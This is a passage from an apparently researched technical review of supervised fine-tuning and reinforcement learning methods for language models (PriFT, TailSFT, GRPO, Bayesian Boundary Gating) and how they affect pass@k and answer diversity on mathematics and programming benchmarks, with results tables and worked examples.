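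LP-SFT also uses the pretrained model, but does not change the weight on the reference token. It takes the ten tokens with the highest pretrained probabilities, removes the reference token if it is among them, and adds a penalty when the relative odds of the rest change. If "tea" was four times as likely as "juice" before fine-tuning, the penalty is meant to keep that ratio. It applies only to the ratios among the alternatives, not to their total probability, so the reference token can still rise to probability 1.

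The table compares PriFT-mass and LP-SFT with cross-entropy and with the model before fine-tuning. Scores for the first two models are averages over five mathematics tests, and scores for the third are for MATH500.

| Model | Score | Before fine-tuning | Cross-entropy | DFT | New method |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Qwen2.5-Math-7B (PriFT-mass) | pass@1 | 21.0% | 23.5% | 35.9% | 40.7% |
| | pass@16 | 64.1% | 55.5% | 53.9% | 69.6% |
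| Qwen3-8B-Base (PriFT-mass) | pass@1 | 29.9% | 23.2% | 36.4% | 39.2% |
| | pass@16 | 66.4% | 55.0% | 57.4% | 65.6% |
| Qwen3-14B (LP-SFT) | pass@1 | 69.5% | 51.6% | 40.1% | 64.2% |
| | pass@16 | 89.4% | 85.8% | 62.2% | 89.2% |

PriFT improves substantially on cross-entropy in both scores. The averages depend heavily on AIME and AMC, which have only 30 and 40 problems, but for Qwen2.5-Math-7B pass@16 also rose by 3 to 7 points on each of the three larger tests. The comparison with DFT is cleaner because the only difference is that the weights come from the pretrained model instead of the current one. This change raised pass@16 by 14.8 points for Qwen2.5-Math-7B and 6.4 for Qwen3-8B.

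Only Qwen2.5-Math-7B ended up clearly ahead of its untouched version on both measures. LP-SFT scored below the original Qwen3-14B on both, and PriFT-mass slightly lowered Qwen3-8B's pass@16. Cross-entropy made two of the three models worse even at pass@1, so the training solutions were probably no better than what those models could already write. A loss that makes a model learn less from such data will beat cross-entropy partly because it changes the model less.

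PriFT and TOFU allow a rough comparison because both teams trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B for one epoch on 100,000 examples from the same collection. In both studies, training with cross-entropy gave 54% pass@1 on MATH problems. PriFT-mass reached 73.8% pass@1 and 92.2% pass@16, while TOFU reached 53.8% and 86.0%. The comparison is inconclusive because the teams used different temperatures, and Klypa and Cherednichenko trained only a small set of added weights. Still, it casts doubt on the idea that unlikely reference tokens should get extra weight, at least when the model is already strong in the subject.

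### More varied data with the same loss

In *Don't Repeat Yourself*, Fithian, Skobelev and Han (2026) keep the cross-entropy loss but change the training answers. Their model writes five solutions to each programming problem in sequence, each time with its earlier attempts and a request for a different solution in the prompt. They then remove the earlier attempts from the prompt and fine-tune the model on all five solutions, without checking whether they are correct. The model learns to produce, from the plain prompt, the variety it could previously produce only when asked for a different solution.

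They tested this on Qwen3-4B-Instruct with 200 samples per problem. As a control, they fine-tuned the same model on five solutions it had written independently.

| Test | pass@1 before | pass@1 after | pass@100 before | pass@100 after | Change in pass@100, control |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| HumanEval+ | 75.7% | 73.5% | 85.1% | 96.0% | +0.7 points |
| MBPP+ | 66.5% | 64.8% | 74.9% | 87.4% | +1.8 points |
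| DS-1000 (data science) | 35.7% | 29.3% | 50.7% | 63.2% | −3.4 points |

The fine-tuned model overtook the original at two or three tries per problem. The gains also held when the model was trained on half the problems and tested on the other half, so memorised solutions don't explain them. Correct programs also varied more, in both structure and wording.

A higher temperature explains some of the improvement. On HumanEval+, raising the temperature from 0.8 to 2.6 increased the original model's pass@100 from 85.1% to 91.0%, about half of the gain from fine-tuning. The confidence intervals of the two models' best scores overlap. The temperature comparison covers only HumanEval+.

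The control shows that the gain in diversity came from the varied answers rather than the extra training. Cross-entropy can make a model's answers more diverse when the training data are more varied than the model's own output. This supports Karouzos and colleagues' view that narrow training answers cause much of the collapse. A developer who can collect several different solutions to each problem may not need a new loss.

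### How much it helps not to forecast k

Nobody seems to have compared these methods with direct coverage optimization. *Beyond Distribution Matching* (2026), for example, compares its loss with cross-entropy, GEM, DFT, LP-SFT and two others, none of which takes into account the number of samples drawn at test time.

Not having to forecast k is probably a minor advantage, since a wrong guess did little harm in Ousherovitch and Tewari's experiments. The general methods have settings, such as β and γ, that also determine how far the model spreads its answers, and a developer who tunes them on held-out pass@k still has to choose k.

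A stronger argument for these losses is that they take less computation than direct coverage optimization, which needs many sampled solutions per problem when a model writes out its reasoning. GEM and TOFU need only the token probabilities that cross-entropy already computes. PriFT needs one extra pass of the pretrained model over the data, which adds about 17% to the computation for two epochs of training.

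The drawback of token-level losses is that they don't directly measure whether final answers are correct. If the tokens of two reference solutions have similar probabilities, a token-level loss can't distinguish a problem the model solves in half of its attempts from one it never solves, whereas direct coverage optimization with sampled solutions can.

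## TailSFT: fine-tuning chosen for the reinforcement learning that follows

Pass@k matters even to a developer who will give users only one answer. Many models go through reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR) after SFT, and RLVR can only reinforce correct answers that the model samples. Malladi and colleagues designed TailSFT, a variant of SFT, to keep more correct answers likely enough to be sampled during RLVR.

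GRPO weights each sampled answer by how far its reward is from the group's average, so the model learns nothing from a group in which every answer is wrong. Malladi and colleagues used groups of four, so if the model has a 1% chance of solving a problem on each attempt (p = 0.01), only about 4% of groups for that problem will contain a correct answer. Their mathematics runs went through the problems three times, which raises the chance of at least one correct answer to 11%. Progress on easier problems can raise p on harder ones, but until that happens, a problem the model almost never solves contributes very little to training.

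### The coverage profile

Chen, Huang and colleagues link the coverage profile, which they measured in their graph models, to the number of samples a user needs. In symbols, the profile is

Cov_N = Pr[ π_D(y | x) / π(y | x) ≥ N ]

Here π_D is the source of the training data, π is the model, x is a prompt and y is an answer drawn from the source.

They proved that the number of samples needed to match the source grows in proportion to N. Malladi and colleagues give a version with explicit constants for Cov_N at most one half. If a user draws at least 2N log(1/ε) answers and keeps the best, the average reward is at most Cov_N + ε below that of a single answer from the source. For N = 16 and ε = 0.05, this takes 96 answers. In the worst case, the user needs a number of answers of roughly this order.

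Cross-entropy can rank two models in the opposite order from coverage. Suppose one model gives every answer from the source a quarter of its proper probability and puts the rest on nonsense. Its KL divergence from the source is log 4, or 1.39, but its Cov₁₆ is zero, because extra samples make up for the shortfall. A second model gives nearly the right probabilities to 95% of the source's answers, but its probabilities for the other 5% are 10,000 times too low. Its KL divergence is only 0.41, so it has the lower cross-entropy, but its Cov₁₆ is 5%, and no realistic number of samples will recover the missing answers.

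Developers usually can't compute the coverage profile, because they don't know how likely the source was to write each answer. They can if the source is a teacher model whose probabilities they can read. Otherwise, they can use pass@k as a practical substitute, with k close to the number of answers that reinforcement learning will sample.

### Better after SFT, worse after reinforcement learning

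Kang and colleagues trained hundreds of models in both stages, using more than a million GPU hours. They fine-tuned Llama3-8B-Instruct and Mistral-NeMo-12B-Instruct on worked solutions, varying the number of examples and epochs. They then trained the resulting models with GRPO, sampling 16 answers per problem, and tested them on seven mathematics benchmarks.

Among the Llama models, the score after SFT explained only 43% of the variation in the score after reinforcement learning. Mistral's SFT score kept improving for up to four epochs, but its final score levelled off after two. In one comparison on MATH-500, after SFT, Llama models trained on unrepeated data scored 5 points lower than those trained on repeated data, but after reinforcement learning they scored about 6 points higher. Similarly, training on the shortest solutions raised SFT scores faster than training on random ones, but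 led to lower final scores.

The team looked for measurements taken after SFT that would rank the models by their final scores. The table gives the rank correlations, where 1 means a perfect ranking.

| What varied in SFT | Model | pass@1 | Held-out loss | pass@64 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Number of examples and epochs | Llama | 0.75 | 0.94 | 0.95 |
| | Mistral | 0.78 | 0.90 | 0.92 |
| Choice of examples | Llama | 0.69 | – | 0.94 |
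| | Mistral | 0.70 | – | 0.98 |

Held-out loss can't be used to compare models trained on different kinds of examples, because a model has a lower loss on held-out examples that resemble its own training data. Pass@64 avoids this problem but requires at least 64 answers per test problem.

Each correlation rests on only 10 to 17 models, all trained on mathematics with GRPO. The comparison also excludes a third model, Qwen3-4B-Base, because SFT made little difference to its final score. SFT greatly raised this model's score before reinforcement learning, but with most of the training sets its final score was no higher than with reinforcement learning alone, and sometimes lower. Two sets that included the longest solutions did improve its final score.

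In *When RL Fails after SFT*, Liu, Liu and colleagues (2026) took overtraining much further. They fine-tuned EvoLM-4B, a model whose pretraining data excluded the test problems, for either 2 or 32 epochs. Training for 32 epochs instead of 2 cut the entropy of the model's predictions from 0.184 to 0.024. On MATH-500, pass@1 rose from 15.2% to 15.8%, but the gain from extra tries shrank from 15.3 points to 11.2. The table shows average single-answer scores on five mathematics tests and three tests of other knowledge.

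| SFT | Mathematics, before RL | Mathematics, after RL | Other tests, before RL | Other tests, after RL |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 2 epochs | 10.8 | 20.0 | 7.4 | 14.1 |
| 32 epochs | 11.8 | 17.5 | 8.3 | 12.2 |
| 32 epochs, then repaired | 8.1 | 19.7 | 2.8 | 15.3 |

During reinforcement learning, the overtrained model had larger gradients than the 2-epoch model, but its weights moved less. Liu and colleagues call this a loss of plasticity and link it to a less smooth region of weight space. The absence of correct answers may therefore be only part of the problem.

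Their repair takes an equal average of the overtrained model's weights and the base model's. It then restores the original values of the few neurons that contribute most to the overconfident predictions. Most of the benefit came from averaging, which is consistent with Dang and colleagues' finding that averaged checkpoints are better starting points for reinforcement learning. The repaired model had the lowest overall score before reinforcement learning and the highest afterwards.

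Few developers would train for 32 epochs. The results were also less clear on a second task, in which Liu and colleagues trained Qwen3-8B as a customer-service agent. After reinforcement learning, the model given moderate SFT scored 78.3% on retail tasks, compared with 70.3% for the overtrained model. On airline tasks, the overtrained model did better, at 19.9% against 16.1%.

The skills a model practises in SFT also affect how much it gains from reinforcement learning. In *Atomic Skills are the Prerequisite*, Cheng, Yin and colleagues (2025) taught Qwen-2.5-1.5B to answer questions about invented people by combining memorised facts with facts in the prompt. SFT on these combined questions gave 90% accuracy on familiar question patterns but 18% on patterns with relations missing from the training questions, and reinforcement learning then added almost nothing. SFT on the two component skills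 gave only 35% on the familiar patterns, but reinforcement learning improved that model greatly. Part of its larger gain is expected, because it first saw combined questions during reinforcement learning. But it also ended up better than the other model on the unfamiliar relations, however the team divided the combined questions between SFT and reinforcement learning.

### How TailSFT chooses what to skip

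TailSFT changes only which examples count in each SFT update:

1. Before training, compute the starting model's loss on every reference answer, averaged over the answer's tokens.
2. At each training step, compute the current model's loss on each example in the batch.
3. Subtract the starting loss from the current loss, and drop a set fraction of the batch, beginning with the examples whose loss has fallen most.
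4. Update the model with ordinary cross-entropy on the remaining examples.

Suppose one example's loss has fallen from 0.9 to 0.3 during fine-tuning and another's from 0.2 to 0.15. TailSFT would skip the first example because the model has learned more from it, whereas a filter that drops examples with the lowest current loss would skip the second, which the model could already write before training.

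The method adds little computation, mainly one pass of the starting model over the data. For two of the programming datasets, Malladi and colleagues dropped two examples from every batch of eight. For the other datasets, they gradually raised the fraction dropped from zero to one half. A gradual start makes sense because all the differences are zero at first, so the filter has no basis for ranking examples. The selection is repeated at every step, so a skipped example can return later.

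### A graph puzzle with two rules

Malladi and colleagues first tested the filter on an artificial task. Each prompt describes a ten-layer network with eight valid paths from start to end and asks for one of them. The researchers pretrained a small transformer on randomly chosen valid paths, then fine-tuned it on data in which only one path per network was correct. One of two opposite rules determined that path, and a hard-to-learn pattern in the node numbers determined which rule applied.

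Suppose three-quarters of the networks follow the first rule and the model can't tell which rule applies. It minimises cross-entropy by giving the two candidate paths probabilities of 0.75 and 0.25, which yields a pass@1 of 62.5% and a pass@8 of 97.5%. If it gave each path 0.5, cross-entropy would be higher and pass@1 would fall to 50%, but pass@8 would rise to 99.6%.

The experiment showed the same pattern, with a larger gap. Ordinary SFT had the best cross-entropy and pass@1, but TailSFT and two simpler filters all had much higher pass@8. One dropped examples whose loss was below a fixed threshold, and the other dropped the lowest-loss examples in each batch. The team chose each filter's setting by its final pass@8, which gives the filters some advantage. Every batch contained newly generated networks, so repeated examples can't explain the difference.

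TailSFT did slightly worse than the simpler filters. After pretraining, the model gave all eight paths roughly equal probability, so the starting loss barely indicated which examples had room to improve.

### Why the starting model should set the threshold

The starting loss is more useful when the starting model already prefers some correct answers to others. Malladi and colleagues analyse an idealised case in which the best possible model keeps those preferences and drops all the wrong answers. They compare ordinary SFT with two rules that stop training on an answer once its probability reaches a threshold. The fixed threshold is α, and the relative threshold is β times the answer's starting probability. If several models satisfy a rule equally well, they choose the one closest to the starting model.

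For any training set, the best relative threshold provably gives coverage at least as good as both ordinary SFT and the best fixed threshold. It can be strictly better. A fixed threshold low enough for every training answer to reach can give worse coverage than ordinary SFT.

An example based on the paper's proof shows why. The starting model assigns probability 0.5 to a wrong answer, 0.001 to each of 250 common correct answers, and one-twelfth of that to each of 3,000 rare correct answers. The ideal model doubles the probability of every correct answer, so each common one has probability 0.002. The training set contains 1,000 answers drawn from the ideal model. For coverage at N = 4/3, each common answer needs a probability above 0.0015.

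- Ordinary SFT copies the frequencies in the training set, so a common answer that appears once gets 0.001, which is too low.
- About 677 different answers appear in a typical training set, so the highest fixed threshold that all of them can reach is 1/677. That is 0.00148, still slightly too low.
- A relative threshold slightly above 1.5 raises each common answer in the training set just above 0.0015. The rare answers need much less probability, so there is enough for all of them.

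None of the three methods covers correct answers that are missing from the training set.

In this example, training is unnecessary for any N above 2, because the starting model already gives every correct answer half its ideal probability. More generally, the theorem matters only for problems that the starting model solves less than once in N attempts. It also assumes that the developer finds the best β, whereas TailSFT drops a fixed fraction of each batch. The theorem therefore supports measuring progress from the starting model but doesn't predict how much TailSFT will help.

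### Results with Olmo 3

The main experiments fine-tuned the 7-billion-parameter Olmo 3 base model for two to five epochs on one mathematics dataset, OMEGA-500, and three programming datasets. LiveCodeBench contains programming problems. In CruxEval-O, the model must give the output of a short program, and in CruxEval-I, it must find an input that would produce a given output.

| Training data | Test | pass@1, SFT | pass@1, TailSFT | pass@16, base model | pass@16, SFT | pass@16, TailSFT |
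|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | AIME 2022–2025 | 3.7% | 4.0% | 20.9% | 15.2% | 18.3% |
| | MATH-500, level 5 | 24.8% | 25.2% | – | 66.4% | 69.2% |
| | OMEGA-500 | 6.6% | 6.5% | 26.1% | 32.8% | 32.6% |
| BigCode | MBPP+ | 53.0% | 51.4% | 75.9% | 74.7% | 78.8% |
| | HumanEval+ | 45.1% | 46.3% | 79.3% | 76.6% | 80.1% |
| | CruxEval-I | 29.8% | 30.4% | 70.5% | 61.7% | 65.8% |
| | CruxEval-O | 4.2% | 13.2% | 32.1% | 24.2% | 41.0% |
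| | LiveCodeBench | 10.7% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 30.4% | 33.1% |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 55.4% | 54.6% | 75.9% | 75.3% | 78.7% |
| | HumanEval+ | 48.5% | 47.7% | 79.3% | 77.9% | 78.7% |
| | CruxEval-I | 28.5% | 26.5% | 70.5% | 59.8% | 68.1% |
| | CruxEval-O | 12.9% | 16.2% | 32.1% | 38.1% | 47.9% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 14.8% | 14.3% | 32.3% | 31.8% | 33.2% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 58.3% | 55.8% | 75.9% | 81.2% | 82.4% |
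| | HumanEval+ | 54.8% | 51.9% | 79.3% | 86.0% | 83.2% |
| | CruxEval-I | 29.5% | 30.2% | 70.5% | 68.1% | 71.6% |
| | CruxEval-O | 9.3% | 10.8% | 32.1% | 40.1% | 44.5% |
| | LiveCodeBench | 12.2% | 11.5% | 32.3% | 34.6% | 33.5% |

TailSFT had the higher pass@16 in 15 of the 18 comparisons. The largest gains were 16.8 points in programming and 3.1 in mathematics. Scores on OMEGA-500 hardly changed, and scores on two tests fell after training on OpenCodeInstruct. Changes in pass@1 were mixed.

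Much of TailSFT's gain comes from recovering performance that ordinary SFT loses. Of the 17 cases with a base-model score, ordinary SFT lowered pass@16 below that score in 11, and TailSFT did so in 4. On AIME, for example, TailSFT recovered about half of the loss but remained below the base model.

The comparison unfairly favors TailSFT on two of the programming datasets, BigCode and Magicoder. The team used a learning rate of 3 × 10⁻⁵ for SFT but 2 × 10⁻⁵ for TailSFT, and a lower rate by itself helps preserve pass@16. Their tests of other settings on MBPP+ show how much this difference matters.

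| Method and learning rate | BigCode, pass@1 | BigCode, pass@16 | Magicoder, pass@1 | Magicoder, pass@16 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| SFT, 3 × 10⁻⁵ | 53.0% | 74.7% | 55.4% | 75.3% |
| SFT, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 52.6% | 76.7% | 55.0% | 75.1% |
| TailSFT, 2 × 10⁻⁵ | 51.4% | 78.8% | 54.6% | 78.7% |
| SFT, 1 × 10⁻⁵ | 47.5% | 79.5% | 53.1% | 80.7% |

With equal learning rates, TailSFT's gain in pass@16 fell from 4.1 to 2.1 points on BigCode but rose slightly on Magicoder. Lowering the learning rate to 1 × 10⁻⁵ gave the highest pass@16 but somewhat reduced pass@1. At that rate, filtering no longer made a clear difference.

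There is no comparison at equal rates for the 16.8-point gain on CruxEval-O. Pass@1 on that test also tripled, so greater variety doesn't explain the whole gain. TailSFT raised pass@16 by an average of 1.3 points in the eight comparisons with equal rates, which used mathematics and OpenCodeInstruct, and by 5.5 points in the other ten. The datasets also differ, but 1.3 points is probably a better estimate of what filtering adds to a well-tuned run.

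### After reinforcement learning

Malladi and colleagues then trained the models with GRPO, on MATH problems for mathematics and MBPP+ problems for programming.

| SFT data | Test | pass@1, SFT start | pass@1, TailSFT start | pass@16, SFT start | pass@16, TailSFT start |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| OpenMathInstruct-2 | MATH-500, level 5 | 57.7% | 60.3% | 83.8% | 87.1% |
| | AIME 2022–2025 | 14.4% | 15.6% | 32.8% | 36.1% |
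| BigCode | MBPP+ | 69.6% | 73.5% | 75.9% | 78.7% |
| Magicoder | MBPP+ | 70.5% | 73.2% | 78.2% | 80.6% |
| OpenCodeInstruct | MBPP+ | 74.7% | 76.3% | 84.2% | 84.0% |

Starting reinforcement learning from a TailSFT model led to a higher pass@1 in all five comparisons, by 1.2 to 3.9 points. On MBPP+, all three TailSFT models began with a lower pass@1 than their SFT counterparts but caught up early, with rewards rising up to 2.5 times as fast in some runs.

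The learning rate still affects the BigCode and Magicoder results, including the largest gain. The other three gains, of 1.2 to 2.6 points, come from comparisons at equal rates and are better evidence that filtering helps. The team did not start reinforcement learning from the models trained with ordinary SFT at 1 × 10⁻⁵. Those models had higher pass@16 than TailSFT on MBPP+, so starting from them would be the natural way to test whether a developer needs the filter. The error estimates cover only repeated sampling from the trained models, not repeated training runs.

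### A diagnostic for when filtering helps

To predict whether TailSFT will help, a developer can compare the base model with one ordinary SFT run. The comparison uses only problems that the base model solves sometimes, with a pass@16 between 5% and 95%. For each problem, it converts each model's pass@1, p, into an estimated pass@16 of 1 − (1 − p)^16. The coverage ratio is the sum of the decreases in this estimate caused by SFT divided by the sum of the increases.

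Suppose SFT lowers p from 0.10 to 0.02 on one problem and raises it from 0.05 to 0.20 on another. Average pass@1 rises, but estimated pass@16 falls by 54 points on the first problem and rises by 41 on the second. The ratio of lost to gained coverage is 1.3, so TailSFT is more likely to help.

The ratio was above 1 in 11 of the 18 comparisons. On the problems that the diagnostic uses, TailSFT raised pass@16 in ten of these 11 and left it unchanged in the other. In the seven comparisons where the ratio was below 1, TailSFT raised pass@16 in four and lowered it in three. A difference this large would arise by chance about one time in seven. The same SFT run is also used to compute both the ratio and TailSFT's gain, so an unlucky run would raise the ratio and make TailSFT look better. Malladi and colleagues proposed the diagnostic after seeing that results varied, and it still needs to be tested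 on new data.

### When longer SFT raised the final score

Other experiments seem to support the opposite conclusion. Ding, Chen and colleagues (2025), in *Rethinking Expert Trajectory Utilization in LLM Post-training for Mathematical Reasoning*, fine-tuned Qwen2.5-7B on up to 889,000 distinct solutions written by DeepSeek-R1. They started reinforcement learning from several checkpoints and fitted a curve to each run to estimate the score it would approach. With ten times as much SFT, the estimate rose from 80.7 to 84.0.

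The ceilings are extrapolations, but measured scores for a smaller model, Llama3.2-3B, followed the same pattern. Its best score after reinforcement learning was 70.4 when SFT continued until the held-out loss levelled off, and 65.5 when SFT stopped earlier.

Ding and colleagues found that SFT can go on too long. It was usually best to switch to reinforcement learning while the held-out loss was within 2% of its minimum. With a set of 102,000 easier examples, a slightly later switch was best, but the ceiling dropped quickly once the loss had risen more than 10% above its minimum. This agrees with the results of Kang and colleagues, whose overtrained models also had rising held-out loss, and with Liu and colleagues' 32-epoch model, which had almost memorised its training data.

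The amount of fresh data probably explains most of the apparent conflict, because a large dataset lets a model train for longer before it starts to memorise. Ding and colleagues' harmful run on the easier set used less than half as much computation as their best run on the large set, but about four times as much per distinct example. The TailSFT results fit this explanation. OpenCodeInstruct is the largest of the three programming datasets, and the team trained on it for the fewest epochs. Ordinary SFT on it raised pass@16 above the base model's on four of five tests, so TailSFT had less lost pass@16 to recover. On the two smaller datasets, ordinary SFT lowered pass@16 on nine of ten tests, although the higher learning rate may also have contributed.

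A little repetition can still help. In most of Kang and colleagues' experiments, two epochs on half of the data led to a better final model than one epoch on all of it. Fresh data also doesn't guarantee good coverage, as the graph puzzle showed. Ding and colleagues measured only single-answer accuracy, so it is unclear whether pass@k rose along with the ceiling.

For a developer with a large supply of new solutions, the evidence favours continuing SFT until the held-out loss levels off. With a small dataset that needs several epochs, a lower learning rate is the simplest thing to try first, followed by a filter such as TailSFT. In both cases, comparing a few checkpoints by pass@k takes far less compute than running reinforcement learning from each.

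## Reinforcement learning: overtraining on solved problems and training on pass@k itself

Preserving pass@k during SFT helps only if the reinforcement learning that follows doesn't lower it. Reinforcement learning trains the model on its own answers rather than on reference answers, and the most likely answers appear most often in that training data.

GRPO, the algorithm in most of these experiments, raises or lowers the probability of each sampled answer (rollout) according to how far its reward is above or below the group's average, usually divided by the group's standard deviation. If two of eight answers are right, each right answer gets a weight of +1.73 and each wrong one gets −0.58.

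### How training settles on one of several good answers

Dang and colleagues prove that this kind of training can remove variety even when several answers are equally good. They use a bandit, a toy problem in which a learner repeatedly picks one of several options and receives its reward. One option is bad and always gives a reward of 0, while the others are good and always give 1. The learner updates its probabilities with a simplified GRPO or with REINFORCE, an older algorithm that makes each sampled option more likely in proportion to its reward.

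With either algorithm and a small enough step size, the probability of one good option eventually approaches 1. Under REINFORCE, each good option has a score that determines its probability, and this score rises on average in proportion to the option's probability times the bad option's probability. Suppose two good options have probabilities of 0.5 and 0.4 and the bad one has 0.1. The first score then rises by 0.05 times the step size and the second by 0.04 times the step size, so the gap between them widens. Once the bad option has almost disappeared, this average drift stops, but each draw still raises the score of the option drawn, and these random gains add up until one option dominates.

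Penalizing KL divergence from the starting model prevents the collapse. If REINFORCE converges with this penalty, the good answers keep their original proportions, so training preserves the variety among them but can't add to it. For example, two good answers that started with probabilities of 0.6 and 0.2 would still be in a ratio of three to one. This second proof doesn't cover GRPO.

The collapse in the bandit doesn't lower pass@k, because a model that always gives the same right answer scores 100% for every k. For pass@k to fall, training on some problems must make correct answers less likely on others, and the bandit has only one problem. The theorem also describes the limit of infinite training. GRPO skips groups in which every answer is right, and these become more common as the model picks the bad option less often, so the last stages of the collapse could take a very long time.

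### Does reinforcement learning narrow what a model can solve?

*Does Reinforcement Learning Really Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (Yue, Chen and colleagues, 2025) compared models before and after reinforcement learning with verifiable rewards (RLVR). The mathematics experiments used Llama-3.1-8B and Qwen2.5 models with 7 to 32 billion parameters. The trained models did better with one or a few tries, but the base models caught up after tens or hundreds of tries and then overtook them on every benchmark. On MinervaMath, the 32-billion-parameter base model was ahead by about 9 points with 128 tries.

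Lucky guesses could have produced this result, so the team read solutions to problems that a model answered correctly in less than 5% of its tries. On GSM8K, each model had 25 such problems. The base model solved 24 of them at least once by sound reasoning, and the trained model solved 23. On AIME 2024, the base model did so on 5 of 6 problems and the trained model on 4 of 6. The sample is small, but it gives no sign that the base model relied more on luck.

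Yue and colleagues conclude that RLVR makes a model find its existing solutions more reliably without teaching it new ways to reason. Imitating a stronger model, by contrast, extended the range of problems a model could solve.

*A Sober Look at Progress in Language Model Reasoning* (2025), published the same month, found no consistent loss. Reinforcement learning mostly raised pass@5 and pass@10, and when it lowered them, pass@1 tended to fall too. But the comparison stopped at k = 10, before the point where Yue and colleagues' base models usually overtook their RL-trained versions.

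Later results show how much the choice of k matters. In *Understanding Diversity Collapse in RLVR via the Lens of Overtraining*, Chen, Zheng and colleagues (2026) trained Qwen2.5-Math-7B on about 7,500 MATH problems for 20 epochs, with eight sampled answers per problem and no KL penalty. The table compares the base model with the GRPO-trained model.

| Test | Model | k = 1 | k = 4 | k = 8 | k = 16 | k = 256 |
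|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| MATH-500 | Base | 64.5% | 83.8% | 88.2% | 90.8% | 96.2% |
| | GRPO | 77.5% | 84.6% | 86.6% | 88.3% | 93.0% |
| AIME 2025 | Base | 7.4% | 16.0% | 20.9% | 26.4% | 53.3% |
| | GRPO | 10.8% | 19.1% | 22.6% | 26.3% | 46.7% |

On AIME, a test that stopped at k = 10 would have found only gains. The final gap on AIME is just two of 30 problems, but GRPO also fell behind on MATH-500, which has 500 problems. Reinforcement learning can therefore improve pass@k when a user draws a handful of answers and lower it when they draw hundreds, so the two studies from 2025 don't contradict each other.

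### Overtraining on problems the model already solves

Chen, Zheng and colleagues attribute the drop in pass@k at large k to overtraining, by which they mean continuing to train on a problem after further progress on it no longer improves the score of interest.

Some of this happens even when the score is pass@1. After the fifth epoch of a standard run, the success rate on the training problems rose from 69% to 77%, but accuracy on held-out MATH problems stayed at about 72%. By the end, the model solved 64% of the training problems in at least seven of eight tries, up from 16% at the start. On two harder tests, MinervaMath and OlympiadBench, average pass@1 rose only from 37.3% at epoch 5 to 37.7% at epoch 20, the end of the run, while pass@256 fell from 75.2% to 70.6%.

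The team argues that overtraining begins much earlier for large k. If one of eight answers is right, the estimated success rate is 1/8, and 256 tries at that rate would almost never all fail. Further training on such a problem can't noticeably raise its pass@256, but it still concentrates the model's probability on the answers it samples most. Only problems with no correct answer in eight tries have room to improve on pass@256.

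The argument relies on treating 1/8 as the true success rate, and it is too strong to claim that any p large enough to produce one success in eight tries gives a pass@256 indistinguishable from 1. A problem with p = 0.01 has an 8% chance of being solved at least once in eight tries, and its pass@256 is 92%. With p = 0.002, that chance is 1.6%, and pass@256 is only 40%. At p = 0.01, a small increase in p still raises pass@256 about 20 times as much as it raises pass@1.

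How often such cases occur depends on the training set. If all values of p are equally common, problems with exactly one success in eight tries have an average pass@256 of 99.9%. That assumption may be fair for MATH, where this model succeeded in most of its tries, but it would be a poor one for problems that the model rarely solves.

Mistakes in the other direction are more common. The model fails all eight attempts at a problem with p = 0.05 66% of the time, although the problem's pass@256 is nearly 100%. The team acknowledges that the group with no successes contains many problems like this. Drawing 32 answers instead of eight would lower the chance of seeing no successes to 19%.

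### Training only on unsolved problems

To test their account, Chen, Zheng and colleagues trained only on problems that the model had solved a particular number of times in eight tries. Training only on problems it had never solved raised pass@256 above the base model's on the harder tests. Training on problems it had solved one, four or eight times tended to lower pass@256, with larger declines for problems solved more often.

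GRPO would provide no training signal from the first group, because it had no correct answers to reinforce. The team instead gave every wrong answer a reward of −1, so training made those answers less likely and moved probability to answers the model hadn't sampled. The group with eight successes received only positive rewards. Lowering the probability of sampled answers often spreads a model's probability more widely, whatever the problem, so the experiment can't separate the effect of choosing unsolved problems from the effect of discouraging common answers.

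*Curriculum Reinforcement Learning Can Incentivize Reasoning Capacity in LLMs* (2026) gives another explanation for the limits of RLVR. It argues that standard training can't get a model to solve problems beyond those the base model solves, because problems with no correct rollout provide no successful reasoning to reinforce. The restricted runs suggest that a model can still benefit from such problems if the algorithm learns from failures.

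The team also looked for problems that became solvable during ordinary training. The base model failed 265 of the 976 problems in three held-out tests on all 256 tries. The trained model solved 70 of these at least once after two epochs, but only 38 by epoch 20. By then it also failed 152 of the 711 problems that the base model could solve. The team concludes that RLVR teaches new abilities, but that these gains don't show in the total score because the losses are larger.

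The evidence for the losses is much stronger than the evidence for the gains. The base model had at least five correct answers on 32 of the 152 lost problems. If p had not changed, five successes would all fall in the first batch of 256 only about 3% of the time. Of the 70 newly solved problems, three had five or more correct answers. A problem with p = 0.002 fails 256 times in a row 60% of the time, so the base model would probably have solved some of the 265 with another 256 tries. Drawing that second batch would have shown how many of the 70 were due to chance.

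### Gating and early stopping

The team's method, Bayesian Boundary Gating, weights each problem by the expected gain in pass@k from a small increase in p. Pass@k rises with p at a rate of k(1 − p)^(k−1). Since p is unknown, the method starts by assuming that all values are equally likely, updates this assumption with the number of successes in eight tries, and averages the rate over the updated distribution of p. With k = 16, the weights are 6.0 for no successes, 2.1 for one, 0.66 for two and 0.19 for three. Problems with four or more successes get no weight. A problem with one success still gets about a third of the maximum weight, so the method doesn't depend on the claim that one success is enough.

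The team applied these weights to a version of REINFORCE that gives correct answers 0.3 times their usual weight. The table compares the result with the ungated algorithm and with two simpler changes. Each entry gives pass@1, then pass@256, in percent.

| Training | MATH-500 | OlympiadBench | MinervaMath | AIME 2025 |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| None (base model) | 64.5 / 96.2 | 28.5 / 78.5 | 24.4 / 80.9 | 7.4 / 53.3 |
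| No gating, 20 epochs | 76.5 / 94.4 | 38.5 / 73.7 | 38.9 / 77.9 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| No gating, stopped after 5 epochs | 74.0 / 96.6 | 36.3 / 77.4 | 36.0 / 79.4 | 9.1 / 53.3 |
| Skipping problems solved 6 or more times in 8 | 73.6 / 96.0 | 37.9 / 77.2 | 35.0 / 80.8 | 9.7 / 53.3 |
| Gating | 75.6 / 96.6 | 37.1 / 78.5 | 37.1 / 81.1 | 9.9 / 63.3 |

Gating kept most of the gain in pass@1 without lowering pass@256 on any test. It raised pass@256 above the base model's only on AIME, by three problems, and matched it on the other tests. These results are stronger evidence that gating preserves the range of problems the model can solve than that it extends that range.

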